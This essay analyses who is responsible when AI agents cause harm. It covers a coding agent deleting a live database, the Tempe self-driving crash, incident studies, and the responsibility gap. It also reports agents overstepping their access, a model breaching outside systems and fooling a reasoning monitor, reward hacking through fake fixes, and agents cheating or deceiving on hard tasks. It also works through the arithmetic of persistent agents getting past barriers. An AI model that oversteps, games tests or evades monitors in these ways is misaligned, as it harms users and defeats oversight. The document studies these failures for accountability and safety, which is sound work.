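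|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, developer of the model | To release a model that would sometimes delete things on a guess | Yes, if training could have removed the tendency, which is uncertain |
| Cursor, developer of the agent software | To let this command run without a person's approval | Yes |
| PocketOS, deployer | To leave a powerful token where the agent could read it | Yes |
| PocketOS, deployer | To keep no recent backup outside Railway | No, but recovery would have been quicker |
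| PocketOS, user | To set the agent a routine task in the test environment | Only by not using the agent for it |
| Railway, host | To issue a token that could delete anything in the account | Yes, if the token had covered web addresses only |
| Railway, host | To carry out deletions at once when a program requested them | Yes, if someone had noticed during the delay |

Changing any one of several of these decisions would have prevented the harm, so no single person or company caused it. It is more useful to ask which change would have been easiest and covered the most cases. Railway's delay is the best candidate. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but the delay didn't apply when a program sent the same command directly. Railway closed this gap within days. A delay also protects against a tired engineer or a thief with a stolen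 token, and it works even if nobody understands why the agent deleted the volume.

The companies disagree about the token. Crane complains that all of Railway's tokens carried full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, limited to a single project or to one environment within it, but admits that the process for creating tokens made it easiest to end up with the broadest kind. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also records the token as broadly scoped. If PocketOS needed the token to manage web addresses for its live service, however, even a token limited to that service might have been able to delete the live data. Crane wanted limits by type of action, so that a token for web addresses could change only web addresses.

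Blame also depends on what each party knew beforehand. Crane did not know how powerful the token was, and he writes that he would never have stored it if he had. The companies that sell to users of coding agents have less of an excuse, because this kind of loss was already known. In July 2025, an agent made by another coding company, Replit, deleted a customer's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, making deletions easier to reverse, and working on a planning-only mode for the agent. In December 2025, according to Crane, a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway.

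This history counts against part of Higgins's argument. He thinks OpenAI could easily have solved the problem by telling its agents to find the information without breaking into private servers. But PocketOS and Cursor had given their agent written rules, and it deleted the database anyway. One rule prohibited guessing. Another prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the agent violated the purpose of that rule but not its wording, much as people do when a rule doesn't list every case. Brinsa notes that the agent violated its instructions but never exceeded the access it had.

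The case supports Higgins on the word "rogue". Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described the cause as a "rogue customer AI", a phrase that places the problem with the customer and the AI. But in the same statement he acknowledged that the agent had used an older route into Railway's system that lacked the delay.

Crane emphasized the agent's "confession", which he presents as testimony. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it listed the rules it had violated and said it had guessed when it should have checked. This reply may be accurate, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of almost any event, including one it had no part in, and the agent gave this one after the deletion, in answer to a question that invited an apology. The log of the command and the list of the token's permissions are much better evidence, and they are enough to identify the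 decisions in the table.

Investigators can trace the harm to human decisions only if somebody kept records. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to push companies into logging who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Those three facts would have been enough to answer most of the questions about blame at PocketOS.

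### Responsibility without foresight

People made the decisions that allowed the PocketOS deletion, but nobody decided to delete the database. Even Abdelwahab, who had an interest in blaming the customer, agrees that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database". Both facts matter, and a good argument about one is easily mistaken for an argument about the other.

A person who lends a car to a drunk friend can be responsible for the crash that follows. Similarly, somebody at OpenAI or PocketOS can be responsible for an agent's action even if it wasn't specified in the code and no employee foresaw it. But knowing who is to blame does not explain how the agent came to take that action.

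Higgins conflates two claims when he writes that AI cannot take independent actions. He is right if he means that an agent has no legal standing and no feelings, but if he means that a person selected each step, he is wrong about PocketOS, where the agent selected the token, the command and the volume. He doesn't need the second claim to hold a company responsible. A company that gives software wide freedom to act is responsible for having done so, and the more freedom it gives, the more careful it ought to be.

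Zweifel-Keegan reports that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, testifying to a US Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026, agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators. But Ohm warned that American hacking law is poorly suited to these cases because it depends on showing that a person intended the access.

An accident can also be foreseeable in general but not in detail. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would find this token on a Friday afternoon. After the Replit deletion, though, anyone who sold or used coding agents could have predicted that one with broad access would eventually delete something important. That general prediction is enough to support a charge of carelessness, but it is less useful for prevention because engineers can't tell from it which of the many possible routes to block.

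The comparison with a telephone outage is weaker here, and Quiggin gives most of the reasons himself. Early programmers could usually find the cause of a failure if they kept looking, and in one famous case it was a moth stuck in the machinery. He writes that it may be possible to find out what an agent did, but that nobody can inspect hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and work out why. That is probably a little too strong, since researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a model, but they cannot yet do it completely enough to debug an agent as they would a telephone exchange.

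He also grants that the point of giving a program a task is for it to get round obstacles, and he expects an agent to treat external constraints as more obstacles. A failed telephone exchange, by contrast, doesn't look for a way past the repair, and even a grass fire stops at a wide enough strip of bare earth instead of searching for a gap.

These admissions don't change his conclusion about responsibility, but they do change the reason for it. The telephone companies were at fault because they made a mistake that they could have found and corrected. An AI company may have no such mistake to find. Its fault, if there is one, is that it released a program it could not fully inspect, with enough access to do serious harm. That is a good ground for blame, and arguably a more serious one, but it calls for a different remedy because the company can't just correct a faulty line of code.

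### Whether useful capacities must go

Quiggin calls it extremely naive to rely on "guardrails". He concludes that in most cases companies will have to give up many of the abilities that make agents useful, such as logging in to sites with passwords or making payments for the user.

Withholding a password is itself an external constraint, so if agents get round every constraint, they will get round this one too. PocketOS comes close to being an example, because nobody gave the agent a token for deleting databases, but it found one in a file. But if some constraints do hold, companies may be able to keep a capacity and constrain it. Quiggin needs to explain why removing a capacity works when limiting it doesn't.

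His argument would be stronger if it distinguished written rules, which work only if the model follows them, from limits that another computer enforces. Crane's experience is good evidence that written rules aren't enough. Suppose instead that a bank refuses to let an agent spend more than $50 a day and holds each payment for a day so that the customer can cancel it. The agent may well treat the limit as an obstacle, but it would have to break into the bank or find another account to get past it. The website's access controls in the Australian break-in were also outside the agent, and they had a weakness, so such limits do fail, but they are still far harder to get past than a sentence in a prompt.

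Quiggin's list of what to abandon doesn't match the accidents very well either. Taking away passwords and payments would not have prevented the Australian break-in, because the agent exploited a flaw in a website. He counts internet search and software coding among the benign uses that would survive, yet the Australian agents were looking for information online and the PocketOS agent was a coding tool. The type of use is a poor guide to the risk, because a program that suggests code for an engineer to run is fairly safe, but the same program can delete a company's records if it has permission to run the code and access to a token.

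Quiggin's concessions support a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. For each capacity, a company can ask what the worst action it allows would be, whether anyone could undo that action, and whether anything besides the agent's own compliance could stop it. Deleting a database passes this test if there is a 48-hour delay and a separate backup. Publishing private medical records fails because nobody can unpublish them, so Quiggin's advice to give up the capacity seems right in that case. This test would leave agents slower and less convenient than their makers would like, but able to do much more than Quiggin would allow.

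His second argument doesn't require anyone to draw up the list in advance. He expects that if AI companies had to pay for the damage, they would first ask "what could go wrong if we let it run", and would drop the capacities that cost more in damages than they earn. Users alone may not apply that pressure. Days after losing his database, Crane told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would keep using it every day, although he also said that every tool his industry had built assumed "a human in the loop".

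## Checking whether the person in charge had control

A person overseeing an AI system is a safeguard only if they can affect what it does. Drivers can see the road, steer and brake, which is largely why people hold them answerable for crashes. Before holding someone answerable for an AI system in the same way, it is worth asking whether they could see what the system was doing, understand it, stop it in time and undo the result.

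Drivers can usually do the first three but not the fourth. With agents, the fourth can make up for a lack of the other three, as a delay before the deletion would have done at PocketOS.

Having a brake pedal within reach doesn't settle the matter even for cars, as a fatal crash in Arizona made clear.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo to which Uber, the ride-hailing company, had added its own sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, a trained operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if anything went wrong. The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is a US agency that investigates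 transport accidents but does not assign blame.)

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. That left enough time to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Placed her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
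| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary, then as driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between those two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Registered an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

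Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Uber's design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though the company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect them.

By the time the software registered an emergency, only hard braking could have helped, and Uber had restricted that too. Its engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they made the software wait for one second, during which it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Vasquez got no warning when that second began. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether, and by then braking couldn't. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

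Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes couldn't resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

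Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

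Uber had made such a lapse more likely. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings but still caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

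The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also said two other factors contributed, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

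### The criminal cases

Only one of these parties faced a criminal charge. Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In a letter of 4 March 2019, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and sent the case back (Polk, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office didn't explain its reasons.

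Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Gizmodo reported that the plea settled a long debate over who was to blame, and that the human was at fault.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, as Fortune (2019) reported. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora for $4 billion in 2020. But no manager or engineer faced criminal charges for removing the second operator or restricting the brakes.

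### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can serve a similar function. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Her main examples are older than self-driving cars. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level the operators needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full.

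In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot then pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died, and American news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes.

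These operators did make mistakes, and the Air France pilots had the means to recover. Elish doesn't deny this, but she argues that other people had decided what the operators would see and how much practice they would get. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that no dose had been delivered. The accidents came to light only after months of inquiry, and the blame went to the manufacturer. So operators are probably most at risk of unfair blame soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the design.

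The Tempe case fits that pattern in part. Soon after the crash, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator, Vasquez, were possible. Elish, writing before the NTSB published its final report, suggested that Vasquez might be a moral crumple zone. The report complicates this suggestion because Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a working brake, and she was not allowed to use her phone. On the first three questions, she had most of what an ordinary driver has, and she deserved some of the blame.

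But Uber controlled things that she didn't. She could have prevented this crash by watching the road, but the company could have made all such crashes less likely by keeping a second person in each car or checking the recordings. It had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, so it had good reason to expect that another would be looking away when the software failed. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. It is reasonable to expect someone who is watching to respond in 2 to 4 seconds, but much less reasonable to expect a person to watch a car drive itself for hours, night after night, without ever losing attention.

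### How well people supervise automation

The NTSB reviewed the research and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system for failures. They also get worse at this as the system gets better, because someone who rarely sees a failure stops looking for one. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB had already found overreliance on automation in crashes involving partly automated cars in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

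A driver can recognise a pedestrian at a glance, but the supervisor of a coding agent may have to read an unfamiliar command and work out what it would do to a system they can't see. A common remedy is to make the agent ask for approval before it acts. This gives the supervisor time, but somebody who has approved 200 harmless commands in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much participants took part in each stage. The arrangement worked well when the plan was good and people were involved where needed, but participants easily put misplaced trust in plans that only looked plausible. Because the tasks were simulated, participants could not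 lose real money and may have been less careful than usual.

The experiment with the "AI employee" label also supports this, though only for managers whose firms already had AI agents on their organisational charts. Neither experiment tested supervisors who watch an agent work for weeks, when complacency would matter most.

### A study of 695 incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agent failures outside the laboratory. They searched 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They kept the 695 that involved a real agent, a real failure, and a breakdown between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

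Two researchers then sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, which they developed from the reports, and an incident could fall under several. They also coded each incident for the agent's autonomy, which was low if a person took part at every step and high if the agent took the lead while the person only delegated, approved or observed. To check their consistency, both coded the same 139 incidents separately. Their agreement on autonomy was 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

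Of the 695 incidents, 453 were low in autonomy and 242 were high. Five of the 12 kinds of failure directly concern whether a person had control.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The user can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 19 | 19 |
| The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| The problem is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
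| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or put right the result | 22 | 20 |

All 12 kinds occurred at both levels, but in different forms. At low autonomy, people usually needed to correct a statement, such as a chatbot's false claim about a journalist, while at high autonomy they more often needed to correct an action. In one case, a director of alignment research at Meta watched an agent start deleting her email. She understood the problem and repeatedly told the agent to stop from her phone, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and shut it down, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages.

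A rule requiring human approval can also fail to give people control. Amazon normally required two people to sign off on changes to its live systems. In December 2025, its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions while fixing a bug, which let it bypass that rule. Without a second person's review, it deleted and rebuilt part of the system, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

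The table gives counts, not rates, so it doesn't measure how dangerous autonomy is. Calculating rates would require the number of tasks agents carried out at each level, which nobody has recorded. The collections depend on what journalists and others choose to report, so they probably contain too many severe or strange cases and too few that a company caught and fixed quietly. The searches also missed some cases. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests they missed about 230 in all.

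Comparing the two columns is also risky because the incidents span 2016 to 2026 and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so some of the differences may be between old and new products. The study also counts smart speakers and companion chatbots as "agents", and many of these do little more than answer the person talking to them. It therefore isn't evidence of 695 accidents with autonomous AI.

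The researchers conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how someone has set up the agent, not only on the model inside it. This is plausible, and the Kiro case supports it, since different permissions would have kept the two-person rule in force. But the researchers didn't run the same model on the same task under different settings, which is the test they recommend for future work. They make a more modest claim about blame, that when a failure comes from limits on what a person could see, stop or undo, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the deployment, which at Tempe would be Uber.

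### The responsibility gap

So far, whenever the person in charge lacked control, somebody else had it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that with some machines nobody does. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, which means knowing how it will behave and being able to change that.
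2. A machine that learns from experience follows rules that its maker didn't write and its operator can't predict.
3. So neither of them has enough control over some of what it does.
4. The machine itself can't bear responsibility.
5. So for some of the harm it causes, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so he expected society to face a gap that its traditional ideas about responsibility couldn't close. His main concern was machines that keep learning while in use. The numbers inside most of today's language models stay fixed while an agent works, but the second premise still more or less holds, because developers can't check every course of action the agent might take in advance.

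One reply is that the first premise is too strict. A company that carelessly deploys an agent can be responsible for that decision without having predicted the agent's steps, just as someone can be responsible for lending a car to a drunk friend without having predicted how the friend would drive. This reply holds even when the steps were unforeseeable, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable and the company could have reduced the risk.

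A defender of Matthias could answer that this makes the company responsible for the risk but not for the harm. Suppose two companies deploy the same agent equally carelessly, and only one agent destroys anything. Most people would put more blame on that agent's company, even though both companies' decisions were equally bad. This is a real puzzle, but it also arises when one drunk driver gets home safely and another, no more drunk, kills a cyclist. People still blame the second driver for the death, so the puzzle gives us little reason to think that AI has made blame impossible.

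The reply fails in some cases. A company might test an agent thoroughly, limit its permissions and keep backups, and the agent might still cause a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Then there may be no one to blame, just as nobody blames a healthy driver who has a first heart attack at the wheel. This is a gap in Matthias's sense, but it isn't obviously a defect, because blaming someone who took every reasonable care would be unfair. The law can still decide who should pay for the damage without finding anyone at fault.

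Another reply is that responsibility can be shared. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the "problem of many hands" in 1996: when many people contribute to a computer system, it is hard to find anyone who answers for its failures. Elish draws on her work. At Tempe, one group of people restricted the brakes, another removed the second operator and another neglected the recordings, and perhaps none of them alone did anything terrible. It is fair to hold the company responsible for the combination because it could have seen how the decisions fitted together. But if every contributor took reasonable care and no one could have foreseen the harm, there is no responsibility to share, so this reply works only where the first one does.

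*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes instead that a person of sufficiently high rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even without any other causal link to its actions. For AI agents, a named executive would accept responsibility before release. Of the three replies, this one handles unforeseeable steps best, since it doesn't depend on foresight. But it changes what responsibility means, because the executive would have to explain, apologise and perhaps resign without necessarily having done anything wrong.

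Having someone accept responsibility in advance could also create the problem that Elish describes. US aviation rules already make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Vasquez, too, had in a sense accepted responsibility in advance by taking a job watching the car. But she could stop only the car she was sitting in, while an executive could have grounded the fleet, put the second operator back or refused to start testing. Accepting responsibility in advance is fair only for people who have that kind of power and are free to say no.

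## Telling a malfunction from the pursuit of a goal

If an engineer fits a second brake line to a car, the first may still corrode, but the corrosion doesn't shift to the second line in response. An AI agent that is blocked on one route may try another, so a new safeguard can change what the agent does as well as whether it succeeds. This is the most important difference between AI accidents and car crashes, because the usual ways of making a machine reliable assume that its faults don't respond to safeguards.

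Carmakers do deal with thieves, who respond to the defenses they meet. A thief who finds the driver's door locked will try the passenger's, so locking only one door achieves very little. An AI agent can also try another route when one is blocked, even if it has no malice and no aim beyond the task it was given.

### Three tests

A system is goal-directed if it tends to reach the same result by another route when something blocks the first. An investigator with the agent's log, or preferably a working copy of the agent, can look for this with three tests:

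1. Did the behaviour serve an objective, either the task or the score that training rewarded?
2. Does the behaviour appear when somebody puts an obstacle in the direct route, and disappear when they take it away?
3. If somebody closes the detour too, does the system try to get the same result by other means?

The first test is weak on its own, because a malfunction can serve a goal by luck. If a car's brakes fail on the hill above the driver's house, for example, he may get home sooner. The other two tests rule out most such coincidences.

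| Case | Serves an objective? | Depends on an obstacle? | Recurs by other means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst brake line | No | No | No |
| Cruise control on a hill | Yes, it holds the speed | Yes, the hill makes it open the throttle | No, the throttle is all it has |
| PocketOS deletion | Partly, since the agent was trying to clear a login problem | Probably, since the problem set off the search for a token | Unknown without a re-run |
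| Australian break-in | Yes, it got the data | Probably, since the agents turned to hacking when they struggled | Unknown without a re-run |

The PocketOS case shows that one accident can involve both the pursuit of a goal and a mistake. The agent was pursuing a goal when it looked for a token it needed to continue. It then deleted a volume after guessing wrongly about what was inside, and losing the database did not help it complete its task. An investigator therefore has to apply the tests to each step rather than to the whole event.

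Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. An agent can spend hours on something useless in itself, such as opening an account, because a later step requires it. The more detours of this kind an investigator finds in a log, the less the event resembles a malfunction. Water behind a dam seems to pass the tests, since it runs out through whichever gap is lowest, but it never takes a detour, such as flowing up over a bank to reach lower ground on the other side.

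### Re-running a real incident

Anthropic ran something close to the second and third tests after four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The models were doing security exercises that involved retrieving hidden information from a fictional company. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

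In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably run by security companies that check new software. One of these systems leaked login details, and the model used them to reach the live database of the company running that system.

The behaviour easily passes the first test. The model expected the exercise's target to install the software, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise.

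For the other tests, Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the log after editing what it had just read. Hints that the outside systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't significantly change what it did. A line stating outright that the site was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing there in every run, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. This is evidence of goal-directedness, because the model kept working towards the same result after the edit stopped it from using the first site. It also suggests some restraint, because publishing in a simulation would have hurt nobody.

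The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started.

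The model was probably partly continuing a pattern and partly pursuing a goal. The first explanation is reasonable because language models learn to continue patterns. But that alone should produce more of the same action, and this model repeatedly changed its methods while working towards the same result.

The percentages are less reliable than the differences between them. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems, and AI graders judged the outcomes. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

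### How training can reinforce harm with nothing broken

Developers can't score a model directly on what they want, so they score it on something they can measure. Let V be the value they place on an outcome and M the reward that the scoring procedure gives it. A policy π is a way of choosing actions, which for a language model means the probabilities it assigns to possible next steps. J<sub>V</sub>(π) and J<sub>M</sub>(π) are the average values of V and M when the model follows π. Training adjusts the policy to increase J<sub>M</sub>, and the developers hope J<sub>V</sub> will increase with it.

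In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined when this hope can fail. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition, a pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J<sub>M</sub>(π) > J<sub>M</sub>(π′) and J<sub>V</sub>(π) < J<sub>V</sub>(π′).

In other words, π scores better than π′ but gives the developers a worse result.

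Suppose a company trains an agent to fix bugs and gives it 1 point whenever the program passes a set of tests. A real fix is worth 1 to the company. An admission of failure is worth 0, and so is a fake fix that the tests catch. A fake fix that passes the tests is worth −1, because it hides the bug from customers until later.

An honest policy fixes the bug in 40% of attempts and admits failure in the rest. A shortcut policy also fixes the bug in 40% of attempts, but it fakes a fix in the other 60%, and 90% of those fakes pass.

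| Policy | Measured reward, J<sub>M</sub> | Value to the company, J<sub>V</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shortcut | 0.40 + (0.60 × 0.90) = 0.94 | 0.40 − (0.60 × 0.90) = −0.14 |

Training on these scores favours the shortcut, which is worse for the company than having no agent at all. If *s* is the share of attempts in which the model can solve the task honestly and *h* is the chance that a fake passes, the shortcut adds (1 − *s*)*h* to the measured reward. That comes to 0.54 here, but only 0.009 on an easy task where *s* is 0.99. The incentive to fake is therefore greatest on the hardest tasks. A hackable reward doesn't guarantee that anything will go wrong, though, because training can reinforce faking only if the model tries it.

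No component fails in this example. The tests run and the training program calculates correctly. One could fairly call the scoring procedure defective, as Nader called the Corvair's suspension defective, and the developer may be similarly at fault. But a bad suspension fails in ways determined by its shape, while a bad scoring procedure can reinforce any behaviour that earns a high score.

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) describes the danger as AI doing exactly what people ask, like a genie who grants a wish too literally. The paper is right that harm can come from pursuing an objective as well as from a breakdown. But the company asked for a fix and received a fake one, which doesn't meet even the most literal reading of its request. The genie comparison also suggests relentlessness, but Mythos 5 usually stopped when it had just read a reminder of the rules.

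A model that fakes fixes may have learned only that trick, or it may have learned a general tendency to do whatever its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to measure the general tendency. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies then used the style showed how far the model followed the grader's preference over the other authority's.

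They applied this to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In a separate check, an open model that another group had trained to reward-hack had an average gap of 86 percentage points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. One training version of an OpenAI model answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, because a stray note indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers.

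A model that learns to hack rewards can also start misbehaving in ways that its training never scored. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, summarise a 2025 study in which Anthropic trained models on its real coding exercises. The models that discovered reward hacks also went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. According to The Decoder, the misbehaviour was worst in models that Anthropic had warned against hacking and mildest in those it had encouraged to hack. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to hack doesn't learn to associate hacking with breaking rules in general. If so, telling a model not to cheat while still rewarding it for cheating may do more harm than saying nothing. This spread is less like a worn brake, which doesn't make the steering worse, than like a mechanic who cuts corners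 on brakes and may well do so on other repairs.

### The arithmetic of barriers

Engineers often protect against a fault by adding barriers. Suppose a machine has three barriers, each of which fails on 1% of tries, and an accident happens only if all three fail on the same try. If the failures are independent, the chance of an accident on a given try is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose an agent meets the three barriers one after another, gets past each on 1% of tries, and keeps its progress after passing one. It needs 100 tries on average for each barrier, so about 300 for all three. Its chance of getting through within 300 tries is about 58%. If it had to get past all three on the same try, its chance over 300 tries would be about 0.03%.

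Repetition alone does not explain the difference. Cars make so many trips that even a one-in-a-million failure happens regularly somewhere. But a fault that gets past one barrier on Monday doesn't usually bring the car closer to an accident on Tuesday. A jammed seat belt does stay jammed until someone repairs it, and garages inspect cars partly to stop such faults from accumulating, but the jammed belt doesn't make the brakes more likely to fail.

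The figure of 300 depends on several assumptions, some of which overstate the agent's chances: that tries take no time or resources, that nobody interrupts, and that the chance of success on each try stays at 1% however many have failed. In practice, that chance may fall as the agent uses up its best ideas, or rise as error messages reveal what to try next. Some barriers also have no weakness that the agent can reach, so no number of tries will help.

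Interruption probably matters most. Suppose each try has probability *p* of passing the barrier and probability *q* of getting the agent stopped for good, and that otherwise the agent tries again. Its chance of passing one barrier before somebody stops it is *p*/(*p* + *q*), and its chance of passing three is the cube of that. With *p* at 1%, the results are as follows.

| Chance that a try gets the agent stopped (*q*) | Chance that it passes all three barriers |
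|---|---|
| 0% | 100%, given enough time |
| 1% | 12.5% |
| 10% | About 0.08%, or 1 in 1,331 |
| 99% | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The last row matches the result for the machine with three barriers, because every failed try ends the attempt. So a company that notices failed tries and stops the agent can get much of the protection that engineers expect from independent barriers. If nobody is watching, adding a fourth barrier of the same kind would only raise the average from 300 tries to 400.

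Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between deciding to publish the software and succeeding. It spent much of that time trying to get an account, and once it had one, it didn't have to start again. Not all of those actions were attempts to get past a barrier, so the log doesn't confirm the arithmetic, but it does show that an agent can keep its progress over a long period.

The same case casts doubt on the assumption that barriers are independent. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor accepted this description, so it would have missed the incident. One mistaken idea therefore undermined both the model's caution and a safeguard meant to catch its lapses. However, Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught these behaviours in tests.

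### How often agents cheat or overstep

The broadest independent evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared information about how they used and monitored agents. METR assessed whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down.

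To judge whether agents would attempt anything harmful, METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents in which an agent went beyond its task, deceived its operators, or both. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. METR found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

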